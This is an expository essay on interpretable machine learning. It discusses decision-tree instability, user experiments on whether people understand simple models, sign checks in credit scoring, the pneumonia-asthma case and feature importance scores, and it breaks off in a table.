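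They tested the method on six medical datasets of between 569 and 35,954 patients. The most stable candidate tree had an average distance of 2.5% from the early trees, 38% smaller than the most accurate candidate's 4.1%. Its AUC was 0.763 instead of 0.800, which they report as a 4.6% loss of predictive power. But random guessing scores 0.5, so the stable tree lost about 12% of the more accurate tree's advantage over guessing.

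The 38% also compares two trees from the new method, so it doesn't measure improvement over ordinary training. The most stable candidate was more accurate than ordinary trees on three of the six datasets, so choosing stability may sacrifice little accuracy compared with what most analysts do now. The size of the stability gain is less certain, because the researchers selected the stable tree for its small distance from the early trees and then used the same distance to measure the improvement. Part of the gain therefore comes from the selection itself.

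### Can better training stop the tree from changing?

One remedy is to fit the whole tree at once instead of choosing each test greedily. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a method that minimises the tree's total error plus a penalty for each test. It starts with a random tree and visits the nodes in random order, trying to delete or replace each test and to add new ones at the leaves. It keeps any change that lowers the total and stops when no single change helps. It then repeats the search from other random trees and keeps the best tree. Across 60 datasets, such trees were clearly more accurate than CART's.

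However, Bertsimas and Digalakis report that optimal trees still change, though less than greedy ones. The hospital's one-test trees show why better optimisation can't solve the problem. With no later tests to plan for, a greedy algorithm that minimises errors already finds the best tree. Before the hospital removes the two patients, the blood test makes 20 errors and the scan makes 22. Afterwards, they make 20 each. Removing one more such patient would make the scan better, so even a perfect algorithm would have to switch to it.

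A representative tree is a single tree built to resemble the trees in a random forest. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) trained a forest, collected all the splits in its trees, and built a new tree from them, each time adding the split that brought it closest on average to the trees in the forest. They compared representative trees with ordinary ones on 21 benchmark datasets and on a survey of 3,683 Americans, where the task was to predict a measure of long-term blood sugar. When they trained the trees repeatedly on different parts of the survey, the representative trees used the same seven of nine features every time. The ordinary trees always used the same two features, never used another two, and varied in which of the rest they used.

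Although the representative trees had a more consistent structure, their predictions on the survey data were only about as stable as the ordinary trees' and slightly less accurate. Their advantage in choosing features is also partly by design, because the researchers built them to match the features used in the forest and then judged them on how consistently they used the same features. When the researchers built trees to match the forest's predictions instead, the choice of features became less stable and the predictions slightly more stable.

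Averaging many trees can do more to stabilise the predictions. In the cause-of-death data, Edelhertz and colleagues trained 500 trees, each on a random half of the cases, and averaged their outputs. This cut the share of predictions that changed between bootstrap samples from 31.7% to 12.5%. Averaging helps because about half of the trees never see any given case, so no single case can influence them all. But the share that changed when they removed one case rose from 0.2% to 1.3%, because choosing the halves at random adds some variation. Random forests also restrict each split to a random subset of the features. For an idealised type of tree, *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) proves that this makes the structure more stable too, if the trees are shallow and the subsets are small.

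Edelhertz and colleagues also tried a vote among trees from the Rashomon set. On the home-equity loans, this reduced the share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%, the same as averaging trees trained on random halves. On their other datasets, neither method usually helped much. With any of these averages, there is also no longer a single path to the answer. A patient wanting the reason would have to trace their case through hundreds of trees, many of which might disagree with the final prediction. Representative and stabilised trees keep the single path but improve predictions less than averaging does.

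### Does an unstable tree explain anything?

Murdoch and colleagues warned in 2019 that "one should not interpret parts of a model which are not stable" (quoted by Edelhertz and colleagues). Bertsimas and Digalakis write that a model that changes greatly after a slight change in the data can't provide trustworthy knowledge about the underlying problem.

This is too strict if the question is how the model in use classifies people. If the hospital adopts the one-test tree based on the scan, a patient with a negative scan can see why the tree classified them as healthy, and that a positive scan would have changed the answer. Two more patients in the training data might have produced a different tree, but the hospital isn't using that tree. The explanation is correct unless the hospital has retrained the model without telling anyone.

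The warning is right about claims that go beyond the model. A doctor who saw only this tree might conclude that the scan matters for the disease and the blood test doesn't. In the hospital's records, the two are almost equally informative, and the tree omits the blood test because of a difference of 0.0005 in the score. The diagram doesn't show how close the choice was, but an analyst can find out by printing the score of the second-best test at each node, retraining the tree on resampled data, or listing the Rashomon set and checking which features appear throughout it.

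Such checks can also show that part of a tree is reliable. In the blood-sugar survey, the two features that every ordinary tree used have much better support than those that only some trees used. Arslan and colleagues found that even the single best tree can give a fair idea of which features matter. On 19 of 29 datasets, its five most important features were nearly the same as those from the best 10,000 trees. Using the best 100 trees raised this to 26 datasets.

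This instability is a bigger problem for a person who wants the tree to justify a decision. The hospital's two one-test trees disagree on 24 patients. Each of these patients would get a correct account of how the tree in use classified them, but the other tree, which makes exactly as many errors, would have given them the opposite answer. The explanation provides no reason to prefer one tree to the other. The hospital could at least run both trees to identify these patients and order further tests for them.

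Stability can't establish causation either. Breiman's District N split might have reappeared in every resample of the Colorado court records without showing why cases there took longer.

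## Do people understand and correct simple models better than opaque ones?

With enough patience, anyone can work out what a short formula or a small tree will predict. Experiments have tested whether people can do this in practice, and whether they follow a model when it is right, notice when it is wrong, and know what an explanation leaves out. People find it easier to predict the output of simple models, at least while the models stay very small. Simple models have shown no clear advantage on the other three measures, and in one case seeing the coefficients did harm.

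### Predicting the model's output

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition test and said they had tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, all trained on invented data with two to five features, named only by letters. The tree was shown as a diagram and the other two as worksheets, in which people multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and put the total through a formula. Participants first worked out the model's yes/no answer for one case. They then had to give the new answer after a slight change to one input, without a fresh worksheet.

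| | First case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did clearly best with the tree. They did better with the logistic regression than with the network on the changed case, but the difference on the first case, 64% against 60%, could easily be chance. Slack and colleagues count a model as interpretable if people beat guessing on both tasks, which they did with the tree and the logistic regression but not with the network. This is a low standard, because guessing gets half the answers right. The 64% for the logistic regression is what we would expect if about 27% of people could do the task and everyone else guessed. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network.

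The worksheet also made the logistic regression look harder than it is. People had to type the sigmoid, with its negative exponent, into a search engine and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the weighted sum is zero or more, so someone who understood the model could have skipped the sigmoid. The experiment therefore tested whether people could follow instructions, which is all that Lipton's simulatability requires, and many of them failed to do so.

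People also made more mistakes with a tree when the answer was further down, and they consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. Every network needed more operations than any logistic regression, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of size when comparing the two.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a more familiar subject. Across four experiments, 3,800 Americans estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. One version of the model used two features:

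$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The other version kept these coefficients and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same prediction, after rounding, for nearly all the apartments. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

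The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the selling prices of twelve new ones. Before each estimate, people with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction.

People who saw the two coefficients made the smallest errors in guessing the model's prediction, and people who saw eight made the largest, larger even than people who saw none. The second experiment found the same pattern with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American housing. A sum of eight terms is still a very simple model by textbook standards, and anyone with a calculator could have worked out the prediction exactly, though few people seem to have tried.

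### Trees, tables, rules and black boxes

Experiments have produced conflicting results about the best way to write down rules. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared trees with lists of rules and with decision tables, which set out the combinations of conditions in a grid. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), reports that the tables had a significant advantage. But *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, an experiment with a program for building decision-support systems, found that people rated trees as much easier than other displays of the program's rules, including tables. Trees, tables and rule lists can all express the same function, so these experiments compare displays rather than models.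 The effect of size is less certain for rules than for trees. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared simple models with a black box, using participants who worked in the relevant field. In one study, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail. In the other, 168 people from the property rental business used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one simple model, either a linear regression with its formula or a tree with its diagram, and one black box, a random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP, which splits a prediction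 into contributions from each feature.

Participants predicted the forest's answers about as well as the simple models' answers, and they found the simple models more confusing. The linear formula was the most confusing. In the schools study, 41 of the 77 people shown it said they were confused, compared with 22 of 83 for the tree and 14 of 69 for the forest without SHAP.

This is weaker support for black boxes than it sounds. Everyone, including the people with the forest, saw features shaded darker the more important they were to the model overall. So Bell and colleagues compared a summary of a complex model with the same kind of summary plus a formula or a diagram. Their result suggests that the formula or diagram didn't help, but it doesn't suggest that people can anticipate a forest they know nothing about. Each group also gave only 160 answers per task, too few to rule out a moderate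 difference in either direction.

### Following the model when it is right

Predicting a model's output might be of little use to a person if the computer will display it anyway. Understanding the model could still be useful if it helped people judge when to rely on it. On the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

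Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed a visible two-feature model and a hidden eight-feature one, though they had expected people to follow the visible one more closely. People who saw the two coefficients said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but in the second experiment the difference in confidence was not significant. People who saw eight coefficients departed furthest from the model's predictions and made the worst price estimates.

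The distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of influence, because someone may have had the same price in mind all along. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

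Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises the estimate to $900,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also made little difference whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert.

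On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model still made better estimates than people without one. Showing them how the model worked did not measurably improve their estimates further.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

The apartment formula has an obvious flaw. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in an apartment with only one bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the flaw to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. The eleventh apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The twelfth was invented and stranger, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the model predicted:

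$$1{,}050{,}000 + 726{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

People who saw the coefficients could see that bathrooms accounted for over a million dollars of the twelfth apartment's predicted price. Yet in both of the first two experiments, their estimates stayed closer to that prediction than those of people who didn't see the coefficients. For the eleventh apartment, the two groups' estimates were about equally far from the prediction.

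The harm was modest. The published variance figures imply a gap of about $37,000 in the first experiment, which is 2% of the predicted price and about a fifth of the standard deviation among participants. In the second experiment, the gap was about $6,700 on a prediction of roughly $150,000, or 4%. A bigger problem was that every group with a model gave higher prices for the odd apartments than the people without one, presumably because the prediction pulled their estimates upwards.

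In the third experiment, where people made their own estimates first, the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who had already priced the apartment were more likely to have noticed its strange layout. They also had their own first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one, whereas in the earlier experiments they had seen their guess at the model's prediction. People who knew the two coefficients could guess the model's inflated price quite accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People who didn't know the coefficients tended to assume the model would adjust for the odd layout, and guessed too low. If this is right, being able to predict the model moved people's own estimates closer to its mistaken price.

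The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model, and it added an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't, so the number left on the screen can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, both groups corrected it more, and the gap between them was no longer significant. The gap seems to have disappeared for one of the odd apartments, but there are signs that a little of it remained for the smaller one.

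This fits the idea that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. However, the warning was unusually helpful because it specified which two facts to compare, and only someone who already knew about the flaw could have written it. A lender can't warn its staff about flaws it hasn't found, but it could still have a program flag applicants whose combination of features is rare in the training data, which is close to what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's internals until someone wants to see them.

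Participants who saw the two-feature formula understood it well, as their guesses showed. To correct it, they needed to know that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment, which isn't in the formula. Most adults know this, but they have to think of it while looking at a screen of coefficients and products.

### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

People can read an explanation correctly and still believe that it tells them more than it does. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from facts such as glucose level and body mass index. For about half of them the model was a logistic regression with seven features, and for the rest it was a tree that used three. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

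- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as a formula with a table of coefficients
- a decision surface, a chart of how one patient's prediction changes when two features vary and the others stay fixed
- a bar chart of feature importance scores, each of which says how much the model relies on a feature overall
- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change to two of the patient's measurements that would have reversed the prediction

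Participants judged two statements after each explanation, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation showed one statement to be true or false, but didn't give enough information to judge the other. For the importance chart, one statement that couldn't be judged was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer" because the chart shows how much the model relies on each feature, but not whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

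| Explanation | Read correctly | Recognised what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues state the 39% directly. The other three percentages in that column follow from the coefficients of a logistic regression they fitted to the answers.

The two charts were the easiest to read but also the most likely to mislead. People rated them the easiest to understand, and rated the model itself 2.3 points lower than the decision surface on a seven-point scale. For the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than people who recognised that they didn't have enough information to draw one.

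The percentages in the last column may exaggerate the problem. Random answers would have been right a third of the time, so people were favoring "true" or "false", and some may have expected a quiz to have definite answers. On average they chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, when it was correct for four. The statements also differed between explanations. Reading a point off a chart is easier than calculating a prediction from a formula, so the gap between 85% and 50% partly reflects harder questions about the model.

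One of the questions about the tree was also unfair. Participants saw the whole diagram and had to say whether blood pressure had the most impact on a particular patient's prediction. The expected answer was "cannot infer", but a person with the full tree and the patient's data can work out exactly how changing any feature would affect the prediction. There is no agreed definition of "most impact", so someone who answered "true" because changing the blood pressure would reverse the prediction had a defensible reason.

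Still, people seem to misjudge which features matter most when they read a tree diagram. Bell and colleagues asked their participants which feature mattered most to the model overall. People who had the tree did worst, because many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom. In the housing study, 30 of the 76 people with the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade of the house, so at most 39% can have been right. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the same feature. Xuan and colleagues also found that people treated the feature at the top of a tree as the most important. It often isn't, because the usual importance score adds up the improvement from every test of a feature, so a feature tested in several lower places can score higher than the one at the top.

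The people with the tree had also seen the importance scores, but the diagram apparently led many of them to ignore the scores. Some of the errors came from the question, which was about the model as a whole but was shown with an individual student or house. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the individual case.

Participants who saw explanations of the tree were also less likely to recognise missing information than those who saw explanations of the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suspect that a model that looks easy encourages people to read too much into it. The difference was small and barely significant, and the two models also had different numbers of features, so this is weak evidence against trees in particular.

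### Would experts with more time do better?

A defender of simple models can object that these experiments tested the wrong people. Most participants were members of the public who spent ten or fifteen minutes on the task, often for a flat fee of a few dollars, and faced no consequences for mistakes. A credit analyst who has used the same scorecard for years and is accountable for the losses may learn much more from its coefficients.

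The apartment study contains an example that supports this objection. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom flaw by looking at the coefficients, which made it easy to see that the model would overprice extra bathrooms. They say that detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box. Their participants had the same formula but had to price one apartment after another, while the researchers were free to look for apartments where it would fail. Visible coefficients may therefore help someone looking for faults in a model even if they get in the way of someone using it.

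Some evidence also suggests that people who can absorb the extra information benefit from it. In the schools study, participants who did not find the system confusing predicted its output best, and they did better with more information. Confused participants did much worse, except with the forest without SHAP. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at such tasks are also less likely to feel confused.

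Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to benefit from a simple model. Bell and colleagues tested people who worked in schools and property, and simple models gave them no clear advantage. But these people were experts on students and houses, not regressions, and their answers affected no real student. Technical training helps a little. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics read 2.7 of the four explanations correctly on average, compared with 2.5 for everyone else. They were not measurably better at recognising what was missing, although people with more education were. The practitioners at JP Morgan, who did work with models, still misjudged the size of a logistic regression's changes by eye.

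Even when the stakes are real, explanations don't guarantee better decisions. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations of a model's predictions made users more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. They also cite research on an employment service whose staff preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with no explanations. These studies only partly address the objection, because they tested explanations of predictions and did not compare simple models with opaque ones. A direct test would be to give experienced modellers plenty of time with a model that has known flaws, and compare how many they find when the coefficients are visible and when they are hidden.

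## Is reading a model the same as checking it by hand?

An analyst who claims to understand a logistic regression has often only checked that every coefficient has the expected sign. With a tree, the analyst checks whether the first few tests seem sensible. These sanity checks compare the model with what the analyst already believes. They can catch faults, as when the apartment researchers spotted the bathroom coefficient, but if everything looks right, the analyst has learned little.

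### Expected signs in credit scoring

A user called adjn258 described a typical case on a forum run by the software company SAS. Their logistic regression for credit scoring had passed statistical tests of how well it ranked borrowers and how closely its predicted risks matched the actual ones. But one coefficient was positive while all the others were negative, and someone had told adjn258 to drop that feature.

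The model used weight-of-evidence coding, which replaces each category of a feature with the logarithm of the ratio of the category's share of good borrowers to its share of bad ones. With this coding, a regression for default on any single feature gives a coefficient of −1. The positive sign therefore came from the feature's relationships with the others, which can reverse a sign even in a good model. In a related thread, another user replied that such signs are always possible but hard to explain to a customer. The original poster concluded that the problem was more about business than statistics.

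European bank rules include a version of this check. Under a guideline reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017), banks should assess whether the features in a risk model contribute "in line with their economic meaning". They should also analyse how any human judgement affects the model's performance, including a decision to drop a feature because its coefficient has an unexpected sign.

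American regulators replaced their main guidance on bank models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts: assessing whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring the model in use. Reading a model would belong to the first part, where "interpretability measures" are one option among several. The guidance doesn't mention coefficient signs, and it is not binding. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 examination guide specific to credit scoring.

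### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a lender's staff expect risk to rise with missed payments and fall with income, and the coefficients in the fitted model have those signs. The staff already believed both things about borrowers, so they have learned only that the two signs match their expectations. They still can't say how much a missed payment raises anyone's risk or which applicants the model will turn down. A short computer program could compare the signs with a list just as well, and nobody would say the program understood the model. Someone can also understand a model completely and still reject it.

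The match should make the staff somewhat more confident that the model is sound. How much more depends on how often a faulty model would pass the same check. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of a lender's models are sound, and that sound models pass the sign check 80% of the time and faulty ones 60%. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Pass | Fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 720 | 180 | 900 |
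| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 models that pass, 720 are sound, so a pass raises the lender's confidence from 90% to about 92%. Of the 220 that fail, 180, or about 82%, are also sound. If only 10% of faulty models passed, a pass would raise confidence to about 99%.

Faulty models can pass easily because many faults don't change the coefficients' signs. Suppose the lender's records include the number of calls from debt collectors, most of them made after the borrower defaulted. The coefficient would be large and positive, as anyone would expect, but the feature would be useless for new applicants because no collector has called them yet. A model trained before a recession can also have all the right signs and still underestimate everyone's risk.

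A pass means even less if analysts keep changing a model until it passes. Suppose the lender's staff drop features until every sign looks right, but don't fix anything else that was wrong. All 1,000 models then pass, and each still has a 90% chance of being sound.

The staff are more likely to learn something when a check fails, because they have to find out whether the data contain errors, the features are correlated or their own belief was wrong. They can't determine this from the coefficient.

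### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a fault comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

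Another program learned if-then rules from the same data. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs medical training to question that rule. The researchers did need doctors to explain it, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous, hospitals admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The patients had probably also noticed their breathing trouble early and sought help sooner. Together, these differences brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

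The rule therefore described the records correctly, but it was dangerous for the planned use. A hospital that sent asthmatics home as "low-risk" would take away the care that had made them low-risk. Caruana points out that the same pattern would help an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under existing care. To see the fault, the researchers had to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the predictions were for, which the rule did not include.

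Without the readable rules, the researchers might not have noticed the asthma pattern. They never found it inside the neural network, but inferred that a more accurate model trained on the same patients must have learned it too. Testing the network on held-out patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care, so rating them as low-risk would have improved the network's score. The researchers were planning a clinical trial in which the network could have recommended outpatient treatment for asthmatics who needed a hospital bed, and they might have discovered the problem only when those patients got worse at home.

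The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by removing that feature and retraining. They rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model also had a negative coefficient for asthma, but they could change that coefficient by hand to zero or a positive number.

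Setting the asthma coefficient to zero only partly fixes the model, because it then predicts the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise similar patients, even though asthmatics are at higher risk without prompt care. A positive coefficient would be better, but if almost no asthmatics in the records went without that care, its size has to come from outside the data.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, and included terms for ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but hadn't confirmed it. The 1990s researchers had not recognised the lung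 disease and chest pain patterns, although they had a logistic regression with readable coefficients. Caruana and colleagues don't say whether its coefficients for those two conditions were negative. If they were, being able to read them was not enough for the researchers to recognise the patterns.

Reading the curves was more than a sanity check, because the researchers also learned things from some of them that they hadn't thought to look for. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

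The asthma coefficient stood out only because treatment lowered the risk of death by more than asthma raised it. Suppose another condition raises the log-odds of death by 0.8, but the extra care it prompts lowers them by 0.5. Its coefficient would be +0.3. A reader checking the model would accept this coefficient because its sign is right, but the model would greatly underestimate the risk of sending those patients home.

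### Faults that readers miss

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists notice faults less obvious than the asthma rule. This was close to the direct test proposed at the end of the last section, except that every participant had some form of explanation. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each examined a model that used 1994 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model with its curves, and the other five had a more complex model with SHAP charts of each feature's contribution.

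The researchers had built four faults into the data:

| Fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employment listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants made 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though the questions directed them to each affected feature and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a detection. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The false ages produced a visible spike in predicted income at exactly 38. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant accepted the spike because the chart showed it, when the chart should have made them question it.

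Participants did better on two questions that required general judgement. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for deployment, and few people in either group voiced any suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

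The additive model did have an advantage. People who used it read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. But the two groups saw different kinds of charts, so the model's readability may not fully explain the difference. More experienced people also gave lower deployment ratings. The stakes were low because nobody was going to use the model, and the survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves.

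Even an alert reader normally sees only one fitted model. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, studied how much readable models change when the analyst selects the data differently. Using ten public datasets, they fitted each type of model 50 times per setting, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time. They also tried common ways of preparing data, such as removing weak features or duplicating cases from the rarer class. They called these choices "selection bias", but they didn't test the more familiar kind, in which the records leave out certain people.

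The researchers compared which features each pair of refitted models used. The overlap was smallest for trees and largest for linear models, though the linear models were also the least accurate. Rebalancing the classes made extreme outliers among the trees more common. The refitted models differed even though any two training sets from the same round shared eight-ninths of their cases before rebalancing. A reader who approves the top splits of one tree may therefore be approving splits that the next refit would remove.

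The good result for linear models can't show whether a model that passes a sign check would pass it again after refitting. Ordinary and ridge regression give almost every feature a non-zero coefficient, so two fits would count as using the same features even if half the signs had changed. Guidotti and Ruggieri also compared how the coefficients ranked by size, again ignoring their signs. The experiment didn't include human readers either, so it measures how much a reader could miss but not how much readers actually miss.

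### Tests for what the eye can't see

Several tests catch faults that leave a model looking reasonable:

| Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has fitted chance patterns | Held-out cases from the same source |
| Signs or splits depend on the sample | Refitting on resamples |
| A pattern holds at only one lender or hospital | Held-out data from another site |
| The pattern has changed over time | Data from a later period |
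| The signs are right but the risks are too high or low | Comparison of predicted risks with outcomes |
| A feature gives away the answer | Records as they stood on the day of the decision |
| A feature does no better than noise | Planted columns of random numbers |
| Reviewers overlook faults | Planted faults |

In one of Caruana and colleagues' curves, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumped at age 86. They couldn't tell whether doctors treated the very old differently or the model had fitted noise, so they recommend refitting the model on other samples. If the jump persisted, it would be less likely to be noise.

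An analyst can add columns of random numbers to the data as a standard for comparison. A lender could add ten such columns, put all the features on the same scale and refit the logistic regression. If the coefficient for income is no larger than those for the random columns, its minus sign is no reason to trust it. If a random column appears five levels down in a decision tree, other tests at that depth may also be fitting noise. Kaur and colleagues planted faults instead, to test the reviewers.

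The Federal Reserve's guidance mentions testing on held-out cases and on later periods, but not on data from another institution. Testing on another institution's data is the most demanding of the three, because two lenders may differ in their customers, their definitions of default and how they handle late payers.

### The value of being open to checking

Most of these tests would have missed the asthma fault. The pattern was real, so it would have appeared in held-out patients, in resamples and in later years. Data from another hospital would have exposed it only if that hospital treated asthmatics less urgently. An experiment that withheld care from asthmatics at random could have measured their untreated risk, but it would have been unethical. The researchers found the fault because they could read the rule and it struck them as wrong.

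This is the best argument for readable models, and it holds whether or not anyone calls the result understanding, even if the check is as weak as in the illustration. Readers there caught 40 of the 100 faulty models and raised 180 false alarms. If each of the 220 investigations took two days, the lender would need 11 days of work for every fault it found. That is worthwhile if a faulty model would otherwise decide thousands of loans, and even more so in a hospital. The reader also doesn't have to take in the whole model, since a single strange rule was enough to stop the neural network.

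The benefit depends on who reads the model and what they do when something looks odd. Kaur's participants had charts that showed the spike at 38, and most let it pass. Writing down the expected signs before seeing the coefficients would probably help, because it's harder to explain away a surprise after committing to a prediction.

Calling the check "understanding" can also do harm if it persuades people that they needn't test the model. An examiners' manual from the FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, gives bank managers two separate duties: to understand their credit scoring models thoroughly and to validate each model's performance regularly.

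## What do feature importance scores show about a complex model?

A random forest of 500 trees has no coefficients to compare with a list of expected signs, and it has too many splits for anyone to check them all. Analysts usually check such models with feature importance scores, which measure how much a model relies on each feature across a dataset. Molnar and colleagues call the score built into random forests a milestone in the field. Several kinds of score now exist, and they can give very different numbers for the same model.

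### Four kinds of score

Total impurity decrease works only for trees. Each split lowers the Gini impurity of the training cases it divides. The program adds up these decreases over all the splits on a feature, giving more weight to splits that divide more cases, and averages the totals over the trees. The result shows how much the training algorithm used the feature to separate the training cases.

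Permutation importance works for any model. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, for example, and measures how much the model's average error rises:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\text{shuffled } j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here L is the error on one case, such as the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. The model stays the same, so the score shows how much this particular model's accuracy depends on having the right values in that column.

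A third method is to delete the feature's column, train a new model and compare its error with the original model's. This shows how much the feature adds to the information in the other features, but the analyst has to train a new model for every feature.

Shapley scores come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version called SAGE, which reveals the features to a model one at a time and records how much each one lowers the error. A feature's score is its average contribution over every possible order. The more common SHAP divides up each prediction instead of the error, and analysts then average the sizes of a feature's contributions over all cases. A feature that pushes predictions in the wrong direction can therefore have a high SHAP score but a low or negative SAGE score. The number of feature combinations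 doubles with each new feature, so programs usually estimate both kinds of score from a sample.

### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a dataset contains two identical copies of a feature with a variance of 1, and the outcome equals that feature. One model predicts the outcome from the first copy alone. Another adds half of each copy, and a third doubles the first copy and subtracts the second. All three make the same perfect predictions, but their permutation scores differ:

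| Model | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
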